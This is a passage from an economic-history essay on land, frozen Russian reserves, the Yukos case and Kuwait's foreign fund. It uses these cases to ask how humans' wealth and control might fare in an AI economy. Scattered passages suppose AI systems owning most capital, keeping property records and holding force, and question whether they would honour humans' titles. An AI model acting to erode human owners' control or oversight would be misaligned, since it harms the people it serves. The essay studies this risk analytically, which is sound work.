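Companies could also issue shares or convertible bonds while prices were high and keep the money after prices fell. In 1988, Japanese companies raised more than two thirds as much from securities as from bank loans. But many put part of the money into land and other companies' shares and lost it.

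Borrowing against land works less reliably. Suppose someone owns land worth 200, borrows 140 against it and buys foreign bonds with the money. The land then falls to 80. If the borrower has to repay in full, they end up with 80 + 140 − 140 = 80, the same as if they had never borrowed. If the lender can take only the land, the borrower keeps bonds worth 140 and the lender loses 60. The loan protects the borrower from the fall in the land's value only to the extent that someone else bears the loss.

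## British landowners and the fall in grain prices after the 1870s

British farmland lost value after the 1870s because it earned less. This was a more lasting cause than in Japan, where land prices rose and fell without much change in what the land could produce. Railways had reached the North American prairies, steamships had made it cheap to carry grain across the Atlantic, and Britain had no tariff to keep it out because Parliament had repealed the Corn Laws in 1846. The price of a quarter of wheat (about 220 kg) in Britain fell from around 56 shillings in about 1870 to around 27 shillings in the mid-1890s.

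Most landowners let their farms to tenants, who could no longer pay the old rents once grain prices fell. On some estates, farming income fell by half in the fifteen or twenty years after 1878. By the end of the century, farmers grew grain on about a fifth less land and had turned more land over to grass. Owners who sold nothing kept the same acreage, but the price of farmland, after inflation, fell by almost two thirds between the late nineteenth century and the early twentieth.

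Land prices apparently fell further than rents, so buyers must also have been paying less for each pound of rent. Suppose a farm lets for £100 a year and sells for 30 times its rent, or £3,000. If the rent then falls to £65 and buyers, no longer expecting a recovery, will pay only 20 times the rent, the farm is worth £1,300. At the old multiple it would have been worth £1,950, so £1,050 of the loss comes from the lower rent and £650 from buyers' lower expectations.

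The damage depended on what the land was suited for. *The Distributional Consequences of Trade* (Heblich, Redding and Zylberberg, 2024) used records from more than 10,000 parishes in England and Wales between 1801 and 1901. Compared with parishes less suited to wheat, those well suited to it lost people and property value and paid more in poor relief. Owners of city land did much better. According to *The New York Review of Books*, the Dukes of Westminster and Bedford, who had urban estates, came through relatively unscathed.

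Farmland's share of Britain's national wealth was also falling, from well over half in the early eighteenth century to less than 2% today, by Thomas Piketty's estimates. Much of that fall came from the growth of other kinds of wealth, such as factories, railways and housing. The historian David Cannadine reports that landowners made up 88% of British millionaires between 1809 and 1879, but only 33% between 1880 and 1914.

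### Landowners who stayed rich

Records of what British aristocrats left when they died suggest that the aristocracy did not go broke in the last two decades of Queen Victoria's reign. Cannadine's *The Decline and Fall of the British Aristocracy* (1990) starts from the claim that it did and treats everything else as a consequence, according to Bentley's *Babbled of green fields* (1990).

In *A reconsideration of the economic decline of the British aristocracy 1858–2018*, Bond and Morton looked for the estate values of all 4,014 hereditary peers who died in those years and found 3,074. While farmland lost almost two thirds of its price, the average peer's estate grew after inflation and roughly kept pace with the country's income per person. Peers' estates began to decline only after the First World War. Farmland prices rose at least sixfold between the 1930s and the 1970s, but peers' estates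 did not rise with them.

A related study, *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* (2022), also finds no decline during the agricultural depression, but dates the serious decline from the Second World War. It finds that new peerages for rich businessmen had masked the losses between the wars.

These records leave out most of the land. Great families usually held their estates under settlements, which gave the current owner the income but limited any sale. The official values included no land until 1894, and Bond and Morton exclude settled land throughout to keep the series consistent. This partly explains the weak link with farmland prices. But rents from settled land added to the peers' personal fortunes, so a general collapse should eventually have appeared in the records. The most likely explanation is that many peers had enough other wealth to make up for the lost rent.

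After 1918, peers' estates shrank roughly in line with the fortunes of the richest 1% of people in Britain. The top rate of inheritance tax rose from 8% in 1894 to 40% in 1920 and 80% by 1950, and the richest 1%'s share of the country's wealth fell from about 70% at the end of the nineteenth century to under 20% in the early 1980s. Yet in every decade, the median peer who left an estate left more than £1 million in 2018 money.

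### How long their political influence lasted

Landowners' political influence outlasted the fall in rents. In 1880, landed families still supplied 394 of the 652 members of the House of Commons. The Marquess of Salisbury, a large landowner, was prime minister for most of the period from 1885 to 1902. The House of Lords, where most members had inherited their seats, could reject any bill the elected Commons passed. In 1893, with wheat close to its lowest price in more than a century, the Lords rejected a bill for Irish self-government by 419 votes to 41.

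The House of Lords lost its veto after using it against a budget. In 1909, the Liberal government proposed new taxes on land and higher taxes on the rich, and the Lords rejected the budget. The government won two elections in 1910 with the support of smaller parties, then threatened to have the king create enough new peers to outvote the existing ones. The Lords gave way and passed the Parliament Act 1911 by 131 votes to 114, more than thirty years after grain prices began to fall. From then on, they could not block tax and spending bills and could delay most other bills for only about two years. Most hereditary peers kept their seats in the House until 1999.

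Historians disagree about how much of landowners' loss of power was due to their loss of wealth. According to The New York Review of Books, the collapse of land values destroyed their power. But Parliament also changed the election rules in this period. Voting became secret in 1872, so landlords could no longer see how their tenants voted. In 1884, most male farm labourers got the vote, and in 1885 Parliament redrew the constituencies. These reforms would have weakened landlords even if wheat had stayed at 56 shillings. *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth* attributes much of the loss of power to new political parties and the limits on the Lords, which fits its finding that peers were still rich when they lost their veto.

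Landowners also failed, or chose not, to use their political strength to protect their incomes. Germany, where owners of large estates were also powerful, put a tariff on imported grain in 1879 and raised it several times in the 1880s. British landowners had a majority in the Commons in 1880 and a veto in the Lords, but Britain kept free trade in grain. Some landowners believed in free trade, and others knew that voters wanted cheap bread.

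### Millidge's comparison with today's owners

In 2024, Beren Millidge compared humans entering an AI economy with landowners entering the Industrial Revolution. The landowners controlled the government and owned nearly all the capital, which industry needed. Yet within 100 to 200 years they had become a minor force, even in countries where nobody took their land by violence.

One of Millidge's explanations is that landowners knew much less about factories than about farms. A landlord who had let farms for generations knew what each field could produce and could set the rent to take most of the surplus. Suppose, though, that one site is worth 50 a year to a manufacturer and another 200, and the landlord cannot tell which is which. If the landlord charges 40 for each, the manufacturers keep 10 and 160. They can reinvest that money, and after enough years they no longer depend on the landlord's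 capital. Millidge adds that landowners could not easily buy a share of everything new, because much of the growth came from new firms that financed themselves out of profits.

Cannadine's figures for millionaires support the broad comparison, but the timing fits it less well. By 1880, factories had been spreading for about a century, yet landowners were still most of the richest people in the country and most of its legislators. Then imported grain cut their rents and Parliament extended the vote. Industrial growth helped cause both changes, through railways and growing cities, but landowners' influence did not decline simply because manufacturers got richer.

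Many landowners also moved into new kinds of capital, which Millidge thinks is hard to do. By the 1920s, farmland returned about 3% a year and securities 7% to 8%, so an owner who sold land worth £100,000 could raise their income from £3,000 to about £7,500. By one estimate, a quarter of the land in England changed hands between 1917 and 1921. Owners who sold could stay rich, but they were no longer landlords to the local voters.

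Humans as a whole would find it harder to make this move. Landowners could sell to their tenants or to rich manufacturers, but humans together, like the family with 80 plots in the earlier example, hold too much land to sell most of it at the going price. The peerage also raised its average wealth by admitting businessmen who were much richer than the older landed peers. Humanity cannot raise its share of wealth in this way, because it cannot admit rich AI systems as members.

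Millidge does not predict poverty. He thinks the descendants of aristocrats probably live better than their ancestors did, and that humans could likewise become much better off while their share of the economy shrinks towards zero. The peers' estates are consistent with that. The comparison is therefore a warning mainly to people who want humans to stay in charge, and less to people who want them to live well. (His wider argument also covers owners who keep their shares but cannot direct the companies.)

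### An example with land and computing capacity

A change in relative prices can make the poorer of two groups the richer one without any trade between them. Suppose humans hold 90 units of land and 10 units of computing capacity, while AI systems hold 10 units of land and 90 of computing capacity. If a unit of land costs 9 and a unit of computing capacity costs 1, human wealth is 90 × 9 + 10 × 1 = 820 out of a total of 1,000.

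| Price of land | Price of computing | Human wealth | AI wealth | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 820 | 180 | 82% |
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 1 | 9 | 180 | 820 | 18% |

Humans hold the same 90 plots and the same 10 units of computing in every row. Their share of wealth is an average of their shares of the two assets, weighted by how much of total wealth each asset makes up. If land makes up a fraction w of all wealth, then

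human share = 0.9 × w + 0.1 × (1 − w)

In the table, w falls from 90% to 50% to 10%. The human share stays between 10% and 90% unless somebody acquires or builds something. Farmland's share of British wealth took about two centuries to fall by a comparable amount, whereas the prices of AI companies have changed greatly within weeks.

The exchange rate between land and computing changes much more than the share does. One plot buys 9 units of computing in the first row, but only a ninth of a unit in the last. If humans sold 5 plots at the first prices without moving the price, they would get 45 units of computing. At the last prices, those units would be worth 405 plots, more than four times all the land in the example.

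### Who gains when a price changes

As with the land and data centres earlier, a change in price need not harm an owner who never sells. Fagereng, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Asset-price redistribution*, work out exactly who gains and who loses. If an asset's price changes and the income from it does not, then, to a first approximation,

gain = sum over years of (amount sold − amount bought) × change in price ÷ Rᵗ

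where R is one plus the interest rate, so dividing by Rᵗ converts a gain t years from now into today's money. People who sell gain from a higher price, and people who buy lose by the same amount. Someone who only holds the asset gains nothing.

Suppose a plot of land pays rent of 1 a year and its price rises from 20 to 40. Someone who sells a plot receives 20 more, and the buyer pays 20 more. An owner who keeps ten plots was worth 200 and is now worth 400, but still receives 10 a year. The owner has made a large return in the past year, but the yield from now on is 2.5% instead of 5%. For an owner who never sells, the gain and the lower yield cancel out.

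Fagereng and colleagues applied this to every adult in Norway from 1994 to 2019, using government records of debts, deposits, and purchases and sales of homes, shares and private businesses. They compared actual prices with the prices there would have been if prices had only kept pace with rents and company payouts since the early 1990s. House prices rose much faster than rents, and interest rates fell.

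Holding gains averaged 16.4% of people's total wealth, which here includes future earnings, while true gains averaged 0.0%. Individual results varied widely: one person in a hundred lost more than $185,000 and one in a hundred gained more than $273,000, in 2011 dollars. People who were 15 or younger at the end of 1993 lost about $13,000 each on average, mainly because they had to buy homes at high prices, although cheaper mortgages offset part of the loss. People 30 or older gained about $22,000.

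Holding gains were a poor guide to who benefited. The correlation between people's rank by holding gain and their rank by true gain was 0.19. For the richest 1%, holding gains were 44.5% of total wealth and true gains were 3.1%. Norwegian households gained slightly overall, by about $10,000 each, because they also traded with the Norwegian state, which was saving and therefore paid the higher prices.

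These results depend on some assumptions. When Fagereng and colleagues allowed for uncertain earnings, limits on borrowing, the size of the price changes and trading after 2019, the average loss among those aged 20 or under fell from $12,600 to $4,300. In general, the young still lost and the old still gained.

British landowners lost income as well as land value, so even those who never sold were worse off. In the earlier example of a farm whose price fell from 3,000 to 1,300, the owner loses 35 a year in rent even if the family never sells. The 650 of the fall that came from buyers' lower expectations would hurt only an owner who sold. Fagereng and colleagues quote the economist Paul Krugman, who asks "but so what?" about the opposite case, in which falling interest rates make nineteenth-century English estates worth more on paper.

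In the land and computing example, the formula makes the effect of a rise in computing prices on humans depend mainly on how much computing they need to buy or rent. If they use 10 units and own 10, a rise in the price from 1 to 9 costs them nothing, although their share of wealth may fall from 82% to 18%. If they also rent 5 units from AI systems, and the yearly rent per unit rises from 1 to 9, they pay 40 more a year.

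The formula measures what people can consume, but an owner's influence can depend on an asset's price even if they never sell it. A higher price lets the owner borrow more, though in Norway this effect was small. Taxes on an asset's value can also force a sale, as inheritance taxes forced some British heirs to sell land. Most importantly, a fall in price is harmless only to owners who know they will never trade. People who need the flexible influence that Christiano describes cannot know this. If they hold land today and find in fifty years that they need computing power, how much they can buy will depend heavily on prices at that time.

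### What economists expect to stay scarce

How relative prices move will depend on what remains scarce once machines can do nearly all work. In June 2026, Patel interviewed two economists about this. Alex Imas, director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, suggested that human involvement would be scarce. He uses the term "relational sector" for goods and services that are worth more because a person provides them. For example, patients might still pay extra for a doctor to deliver a diagnosis in person, even if the medical practice had automated all its paperwork and testing.

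In one of Imas's experiments, people offered real money for an art print. When only one copy existed, they offered much more if a person had made it than if an AI had. When there were 500 copies, offers for the human-made print fell sharply, while offers for the AI-made print stayed about the same. Imas thinks buyers were paying for a connection with the artist. This result may not apply to the rest of the economy, and Imas stressed that economists lack data on how much people would pay to keep humans involved in most services.

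Phil Trammell, head of economics at the research group Epoch AI, leans the other way. He expects machines to keep producing new goods, though he thinks either outcome is possible. He imagines a Mongolian economist several centuries ago who tries to predict the effects of automation. Knowing only horses, yogurt and yurts, the economist might expect people to get enough of all three and spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people invented new things to buy, and spending on singers stayed negligible.

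Owning an asset that everyone needs doesn't guarantee a growing share either. The number of transistors in the world has grown at least a trillionfold, yet the share of the economy spent on computing has been falling, according to a result by the economist Chad Jones that Patel cites. Trammell describes a pessimistic version of Moore's law in which the value of a unit of computation halves every 18 months because people run out of good uses for it. AI may have changed this. Patel observes that an H100, a chip used to run AI models, cost more to rent in 2026 than three years earlier, even though better chips had appeared, because smarter models make each hour of computing more useful.

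Houses are most people's main asset, and Patel thinks they are poorly suited to an AI economy. A house is valuable largely because it is near other people, which a data centre doesn't need to be. On this view, ordinary homeowners are in much the same position as owners of wheat land in 1875. But if Imas is right and people spend much of their new wealth on one another's company, land in pleasant cities might hold its price as well as the Duke of Westminster's London land did.

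Buyers' preferences also matter. Patel argues that people will spend some of their money on machine-made goods, while machines won't want coffee made by a human, so wealth will leave the human economy and little will return. Trammell adds that owners who never tire of accumulating capital will save more than others and could end up with most of the wealth. Prices would then mainly reflect what those owners want. Imas replies that most people do tire of it, and that rich industrialists have usually ended up spending their fortunes. AI systems might have different tastes, and Imas sees no reason to expect an AI with its own interests to prefer dealing with humans.

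### Measuring wealth by what the holder wants

If machine-made goods become cheap and human services do not, how much richer an owner has become depends on what the owner wants to buy. In Trammell's example, one robot can turn into 100 within a year, so an owner's wealth measured in robots grows a hundredfold. But if the price of a robot, measured in ballet tickets, falls by 99% over the same year, the owner can buy exactly as many tickets as before.

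A price index is meant to answer such questions by tracking the cost of a fixed basket of goods, but the answer depends on the basket, and new goods have no earlier price. A medieval Mongolian, for example, could not have bought a flight to Paris with any number of horses. Trammell told Epoch AI that "real GDP is not a quantity", and the same difficulty applies to wealth over long periods.

The land and computing example has only two goods, so human wealth is easy to measure with different baskets. The table divides human wealth by the cost of each basket.

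| Prices (land, computing) | In units of land | In units of computing | In pairs (one of each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 1 | 91 | 820 | 82 |
| 1 and 1 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| 1 and 9 | 180 | 20 | 18 |

At market prices, human wealth is worth almost twice as much land in the last row as in the first, but only 1/41 as much computing. Humans could not actually buy 180 units of land, because only 100 exist.

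The last column matches humanity's share of wealth in every row because the economy contains 100 units of each asset, so a pair is one hundredth of the total. A share of wealth is therefore the right measure for someone who wants every asset in proportion to its total quantity. An investor who has no idea what the future will require might want that. The measure would understate the position of a community that wants only to farm its own land in peace, as long as its neighbours respect its title. At the last row's prices, it would slightly understate the position even of people who want only computing, because their 180 would buy a fifth of all the computing.

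## Yukos, Russia's frozen reserves and Kuwait's foreign fund

People who only want to farm their own land in peace still need someone to uphold their title, and that is usually a state. States sometimes stop doing so. After 2003, Russia broke up the oil company Yukos and imprisoned its main shareholder. In 2022, Western governments blocked about $300 billion that belonged to Russia's own central bank. Kuwait's government had better luck in 1990, when it lost its whole territory to Iraq but kept spending its foreign investments from exile. In all three cases, states decided what the wealth could do. (A company's share classes can also limit its owners, but investors accept those terms when they buy the shares.)

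### Khodorkovsky and Yukos

Mikhail Khodorkovsky, the head of Yukos, was Russia's richest man in 2003 and a major funder of political movements opposed to President Vladimir Putin, according to The Insider's *London land plot owned by Kremlin seized*. Early that year, Forbes put his fortune at about $8 billion. At a televised meeting in February, he complained to Putin about official corruption. He also gave money to several parties preparing for the parliamentary election in December.

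On 25 October, officers arrested Khodorkovsky at gunpoint on charges of fraud and tax evasion, and he spent ten years in prison. Within a week of the arrest, prosecutors had also frozen about 44% of Yukos's shares, so their owners couldn't sell them. In the December election, the two main liberal parties he had funded both fell short of the 5% of votes they needed for party-list seats, though they might have done so even if he had been free.

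The state then broke up the company through a series of legal steps. In 2004, the tax authorities demanded about $3.4 billion for the year 2000, and their claims for later years eventually brought the total to about $27 billion. A court had meanwhile barred Yukos from selling assets, so it could not raise the money to pay. In December 2004, the government auctioned Yuganskneftegaz, which produced about 60% of Yukos's oil, to cover part of the debt. An unknown company won with a bid of about $9.35 billion, and the state oil company Rosneft bought that company within days. The discount was more than 60%, according to The Moscow Times' *British Court Allows Yukos Shareholders to Pursue Russian Assets in $65Bln Dispute* (2026), so the sale reduced Yukos's tax bill by less than 40% of the unit's value. Yukos went bankrupt in 2006.

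The main shareholders, a group of holding companies that controlled around 70% of Yukos, kept legal title to their shares while the state took away the shares' value. National accounts would record most of the shareholders' loss as a holding loss, just as if the price of oil had collapsed.

### The $50 billion award

The holding companies took Russia to arbitration in The Hague. In 2014, the arbitrators found that the state had launched "a full assault on Yukos and its beneficial owners" to take the company's assets and remove Khodorkovsky from politics, as AP (2025) reported. They ordered Russia to pay about $50 billion. They had reduced the award by a quarter, from about $67 billion, because the claimants had contributed to their losses by abusing tax arrangements.

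Russia contested the award for eleven years. The Dutch Supreme Court rejected its final appeal on 17 October 2025. By then, interest had raised the debt to more than $65 billion. On 2 March 2026, the High Court in London ruled that the shareholders could try to enforce the award against Russian state assets in Britain. Russia had accused the company's former owners of fraud, but the judge, Robert Bright, replied that awards of this kind "can be relied on by sinners, no less than by saints" (quoted in BCLP's *Latest development in the USD 50 billion Yukos saga*, 2026).

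Russia has appealed, and the Court of Appeal ordered it to put up nearly £1 million as security because of a "real risk" that it would not pay if it lost, according to Law360's *Russia Must Put Up Security In $50B Yukos Award Suit*. A federal court in Washington is considering whether to pause the American enforcement case until an appeals court decides a similar one.

By March 2026, the shareholders had collected about $1.9 million, mostly from selling the Benelux rights to vodka brands including Stolichnaya. That is about 3 cents for every $1,000 they are owed. Since 2014, the debt has grown by an average of more than $3.5 million a day, so in twelve years of litigation they have recovered roughly half a day's interest. A British court has also seized a plot of Russian state land in Kensington for them.

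The shareholders have won nearly everything a court can give them. But according to Charter97 (2026), Russia's Constitutional Court decided in 2020 that the government need not carry out such rulings. Most of what Russia owns is in Russia, and abroad the law protects much state property from creditors, especially that of central banks. *Final verdict in the 'Yukos case'* (2025), an analysis by the Warsaw research centre OSW, considers full recovery unlikely for these reasons and because the sum is so large.

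### How a reserve can be frozen

A country's reserves are the foreign currency, securities and gold that its central bank holds for emergencies, such as a run on its currency or a sudden loss of export income. Except for gold in the central bank's own vaults, most reserves are entries in other institutions' records.

When the Bank of Russia buys a German government bond, a company called a depository records that the bank owns it. Russia held much of its reserves at Euroclear, a depository in Brussels. To sell the bond, the Bank of Russia sends Euroclear an instruction, and Euroclear reduces the bank's recorded holding and increases the buyer's. A freeze forbids Euroclear from acting on that instruction, so nobody has to find or move the bond to block the sale.

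When the bond matures, the German government pays 100 in cash to Euroclear, which would normally pass it on to the Bank of Russia. Under the freeze, Euroclear keeps the cash and still owes the Bank of Russia 100. If Euroclear invests the cash at 2%, it earns 2 a year. After ten years, the Bank of Russia still has a claim of 100, and someone else has received 20 in interest.

The European Union has written this distinction into law. *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* (Council of the EU, 2025) describes the central bank's assets as claims on financial institutions and does not change who owns them, but it holds that the cash accumulating at those institutions does not belong to the Bank of Russia. By November 2026, Euroclear had paid the EU about €8 billion in profits from that cash, according to ABC News' *EU proposes fresh $49 billion loan for Ukraine as war costs mount* (2026). The EU has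 used such proceeds to support Ukraine.

### What Russia could and could not do

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the EU and the other members of the Group of Seven froze around €260 billion ($300 billion) of the Russian central bank's assets. About €210 billion of this is in the EU, according to Xinhua's *Most frozen assets returned to Russia* (2026). The Bank of Russia could no longer sell these assets, borrow against them, or use them to pay for imports or support the rouble. Within days of the invasion, it had lost access to almost half of the reserves it had built up for such a crisis.

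Russia still had its gold, which it kept at home, and its Chinese yuan. It could also earn new foreign currency by selling oil and gas. The Bank of Russia raised its main interest rate to 20%, and the government made exporters exchange most of their foreign earnings for roubles. The rouble crashed at first but was back above its pre-invasion level in about two months.

If the reserves were meant to let Russia fight a war despite Western opposition, Russia managed that without half of them. The Council of the EU attributes Russia's strong growth after 2022 largely to military spending, though it notes that the economy slowed sharply in 2025. The frozen half would certainly have made the war easier to pay for, but Russia's oil, factories and soldiers, which no depository in Brussels controlled, mattered more.

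Russia could also retaliate, because European companies owned assets there. It has seized some of these businesses or forced their owners to sell, and in September 2025 Putin signed a decree to speed up the sale of seized assets. Each side's property therefore depended partly on the other's courts.

Private Russian investors recovered much more than Russia's central bank did. In November 2026 the bank's governor, Elvira Nabiullina, said that these investors had regained most of their frozen assets, partly through substitute bonds. A Russian company that owed its investors money through Euroclear could issue them a new bond, recorded in Russia, in exchange for the blocked one. This works when the debtor is a Russian company that the Russian government can instruct, but a foreign debtor such as the German government has no reason to reissue its bonds in Moscow.

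### Decisions on the money in 2025 and 2026

Until December 2025, the European freeze depended on sanctions that all 27 member states had to renew every six months, so any one government could have released the money. On 12 December, the Council used separate emergency powers to adopt a regulation prohibiting transfers of the assets. They would therefore stay blocked even if the sanctions lapsed, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). The regulation describes the ban as temporary, but says it should end only when Russia has stopped the war, has paid Ukraine enough to rebuild and no longer poses a serious risk to Europe's economy.

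The European Commission also wanted to lend Ukraine €90 billion backed by the frozen assets, according to The Kyiv Independent's *EU indefinitely freezes Russian assets, moving closer to financial lifeline for Ukraine*. Belgium, where Euroclear is based, blocked the plan. EU leaders then agreed that the EU would borrow the money itself and lend it to Ukraine, and the EU adopted that loan in February 2026.

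In August, the idea of using Russia's frozen assets came up again, according to Euronews' *Once again, the EU grapples with thorny questions on Russian assets* (2026). In November, the EU's ambassador to Ukraine said that adding the assets to talks on the bloc's 2028–2034 budget "would make the discussion impossible" (Shandra, 2026, *EU ambassador says Russia's frozen assets will stay off the table*). The Commission instead proposed to borrow another €45 billion for Ukraine and use interest from the frozen assets to help cover the cost. EU leaders discussed the proposal for 14 hours at a summit that ended on 27 November but failed to agree (Eyal, 2026, *Fractured EU leaves Ukraine hanging as $64b loan talks stall*). They hope for a deal in mid-December.

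The Bank of Russia responded by suing Euroclear in December 2025 and asking the EU's General Court in February 2026 to annul the transfer ban. In September it challenged another EU rule blocking its claim for €200 billion, according to Sputnik's *Russian Central Bank Challenges EU Regulation Blocking $230Bln Claim Against Euroclear* (2026).

The former Yukos shareholders want the same money. In February 2026 they asked a Brussels court for permission to seize Russian assets at Euroclear that have a commercial purpose, according to ПРАЙМ's *Экс-акционеры ЮКОСа требуют российские активы в Euroclear* (2026). The court refused in March, and their appeal is pending. They also tried to join the General Court case on the Council's side, but the judges found that they had no direct and present interest in its outcome. The Bank of Russia owns the assets and the shareholders hold a final award against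 the Russian state, but neither can withdraw any of the money.

Russia's legal ownership of the reserves has still had some effect. Nearly five years into the freeze, European governments have preferred to borrow tens of billions of euros rather than spend money that belongs to a state they are helping Ukraine to fight. Belgium fears having to repay the assets if a court later rules against it. Other central banks also keep reserves in Europe and might move them if the EU confiscated Russia's. Russia can ask for the money back in peace negotiations, which would be harder if the EU had already spent it.

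A rough formula for the value of a blocked claim is

value = p × F / (1 + r)ᵀ

where F is the amount owed, p is the probability of ever receiving it, T is the number of years until then and r is the yearly return available elsewhere. If Russia were certain to get €200 billion back in ten years without interest, and r is 3%, the claim would be worth about €149 billion now. With a 50% chance of getting it back, it would be worth about €74 billion. Central banks normally keep reporting such claims in full. The same formula applies to the Yukos award, where p for the full $65 billion must be very small.

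### Kuwait, 1990 to 1991

Kuwait had been investing oil money abroad since 1953 through an office in London. From 1976, the law required the state to put at least 10% of its revenue into a Future Generations Fund. In 1987, Kuwait earned $6.3 billion from its foreign investments and $5.4 billion from oil, according to Country Studies' *Persian Gulf States*. The Financial Times estimated these investments at more than $100 billion in early 1990.

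Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990 and occupied it within about two days. Iraq held the oil fields and ministries, and its troops took the gold from the central bank's vault. It could also have issued orders to foreign banks in Kuwait's name. The United States, Britain and other countries froze Kuwaiti assets to prevent this, and the UN Security Council called on all states to protect the assets of Kuwait's legitimate government.

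The freeze on Kuwait's assets was legally much like the one imposed on Russia in 2022. In both cases, banks could not act on instructions from anyone claiming to speak for the owner. But Western governments let Kuwait's government in exile, the real owner, use the money. The Kuwait Investment Authority's own account, *About KIA*, describes how its London office acted as that government's finance ministry and arranged transfers to it in Saudi Arabia, although state assets were frozen.

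With no oil income, the government and Kuwaitis in exile lived on money from investment income and investment sales. This money also paid Kuwait's share of the war and later helped rebuild the country. According to Al Majalla's *How Iraq's invasion of Kuwait dealt a lasting economic blow*, Kuwait drew about $17 billion from its fund to pay for the liberation and support its citizens and the exiled government, and borrowed about $5 billion more. The $17 billion total looks too low, because Kuwait paid about $16 billion toward American military costs alone, roughly a quarter of what the United States spent on the war.

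The coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in February 1991. Retreating Iraqi forces had set fire to more than 700 oil wells and facilities, and the last fire burned until November. Kuwait's foreign investments covered the shortfall in revenue. The International Monetary Fund's *Kuwait* (Wilson, Fennell and colleagues, 1997) described an impressive recovery.

Kuwait's wealth clearly helped its government regain the country, but the United States and its allies had their own reasons to fight, including the threat to Saudi Arabia's oil. The government could use its investments to help pay for a war that others were already willing to wage, and to support itself and its citizens in the meantime. If the allies had accepted the occupation, the exiles might have lived comfortably on $100 billion, but they probably could not have used it to regain their country.

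### Why Kuwait could use its wealth

The table compares the three owners.

| | Yukos shareholders | Bank of Russia | Kuwait's government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main assets | Oil fields in Russia | Securities and cash, mostly at Euroclear | Foreign shares, bonds and property |
| Who could transfer them | Russian courts and bailiffs | Euroclear, within EU law | Western banks, on the London office's instructions |
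| Who had force where the assets were | The Russian state | EU governments | Western governments |
| Did they want the owner to succeed? | No | No | Yes |
| Did the owner keep title? | To the shares, but not to the company's main assets | Yes | Yes |

A strong legal case did not determine which owners could use their wealth. The Yukos shareholders have a final award but have collected almost none of it. They had neither a court with power over the oil fields nor a government willing to act against Russia on their behalf. The arbitrators in The Hague could rule on the dispute, but the bailiffs in Russia answered to the Russian state.

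Whether wealth was safer at home or abroad depended on the threat. Russia's gold was safe in Moscow because no foreign depository held it. Kuwait lost its gold because an invading army could reach the vault, but it kept its foreign investments because they were out of the army's reach. Holding assets abroad protects an owner against invaders and enemies at home, but exposes the owner to the governments that host the assets. A careful owner would spread assets between places whose rulers are unlikely to turn hostile at the same time.

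Whether owners could use their wealth depended most on the attitude of those able to take it by force. Western governments controlled both Kuwait's investments and Russia's reserves, under broadly similar property law, but they wanted Kuwait to win its war and Russia to lose. Respect for title also mattered, or they would have spent Russia's reserves by now. It limited how far they would go against an opponent, but did not oblige them to let that opponent use its money.

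If AI systems kept an economy's records and had the force to uphold them, much would depend on whether those systems wanted human owners to get their way.

### Whether wealth fell before control was lost

Market prices can warn of a seizure only if investors expect it. Suppose a company is worth V if its owners keep it and L if the state takes it, and investors put the probability of a seizure at q. Then, ignoring any extra discount for risk,

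price = (1 − q) × V + q × L

If V is 100 and L is 10, a 10% chance of seizure lowers the price to 91. This drop is a real warning, but it is hard to recognise because shares often move by 9% for other reasons, as Anthropic's did in their first weeks of trading. If investors later think a seizure is 90% likely, the price falls to 19, but by then the owners already know they are in trouble.

Yukos's shares did give an early warning, falling sharply in July 2003 when police arrested Khodorkovsky's business partner Platon Lebedev. But by early October they had recovered to a record high, as investors looked forward to a merger with another Russian oil company and a possible sale of shares to an American one. Khodorkovsky was jailed later that month.

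The steepest losses came after that, and by the end of 2004 Yukos's shares had lost more than 90% of their value. Forbes's estimates of Khodorkovsky's fortune fell even later. They rose from $8 billion in early 2003 to $15 billion in early 2004, when he had been in jail for about four months, and fell to about $2 billion the year after.

Yukos's share price fell too late to warn Khodorkovsky of his arrest. But much of the fall came before the auction of Yuganskneftegaz, so shareholders who could still sell in November 2003 could have saved most of their money. They would have given up their influence over Yukos but kept wealth they could use elsewhere.

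The published figures for Russia's reserves did not show that it was about to lose access to almost half of them. The reserves reached $643 billion, then a record, on 18 February 2022, about ten days before the freeze. The Bank of Russia still counts the frozen assets in its published total, which passed $700 billion in 2025, largely because the price of gold had risen. By that measure, Russia is richer than it was before the freeze. If it eventually gets the assets back, the published total may never fall to reflect the loss of access.

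National accounts would record a confiscation of Russia's reserves under "other changes in quantity". The freeze is not recorded there, because the Bank of Russia still owns the reserves.

Kuwait's measured wealth fell in 1990 and 1991 because its government sold some of its foreign investments and spent the money on getting the country back. Anyone watching only the total could have concluded that Kuwait was losing influence, when it was using its influence. National accounts record such sales separately from falls in price, but a share of wealth combines the two.

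When a group owns nearly everything, a fall in the value of its assets also reduces its share much less than its wealth. Suppose humans own 95 of the world's 100 units of wealth and AI systems own 5. Investors then start to doubt that anyone will uphold humans' titles to their property, and everything humans own loses half its value. Human wealth falls from 95 to 47.5, but the human share falls only from 95% to 47.5/52.5, or about 90%. One week's rise in AI companies' stock prices could easily cause a change that small. The level of human wealth would give a better warning than the share, though it too would work only if investors saw the danger and the assets had market prices.

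A more useful warning would come from listing an owner's assets by who can block them and considering how each of those parties would act when the owner most needs the money. Before the invasion, such a list would have shown that roughly half of Russia's reserves depended on governments that opposed its aims. The Bank of Russia had considered this risk. It had cut the dollar's share of its reserves to about 11% by the start of 2022 and held almost 40% in gold and yuan. But it still kept about a third in euros, and it seems to have underestimated how readily the EU would join the United States in freezing Russian reserves.

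## Norway's oil fund and its votes as a shareholder

Norway's Government Pension Fund Global, usually called the oil fund, invests the country's petroleum income abroad. It is the world's largest sovereign wealth fund, or state-owned investment fund, and is worth more than 20 times the roughly $100 billion that Kuwait had invested abroad when Iraq invaded. Norway's government can use its investments freely, apart from a small holding stuck in Russia, so Norway is a good case for studying what a rich shareholder can get companies to do in ordinary times.

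### A small stake in almost everything

Norges Bank Investment Management, the arm of Norway's central bank that runs the fund, valued it at 22,014 billion kroner, or about $2.35 trillion, at the end of September 2026 (*Current market value*, 2026). About two thirds of that, 14,932 billion kroner, came from investment returns, and most of the rest was money the government had put in. Shares make up 72% of the fund. It owns part of about 7,100 companies, and on average 1.5% of every listed company in the world.

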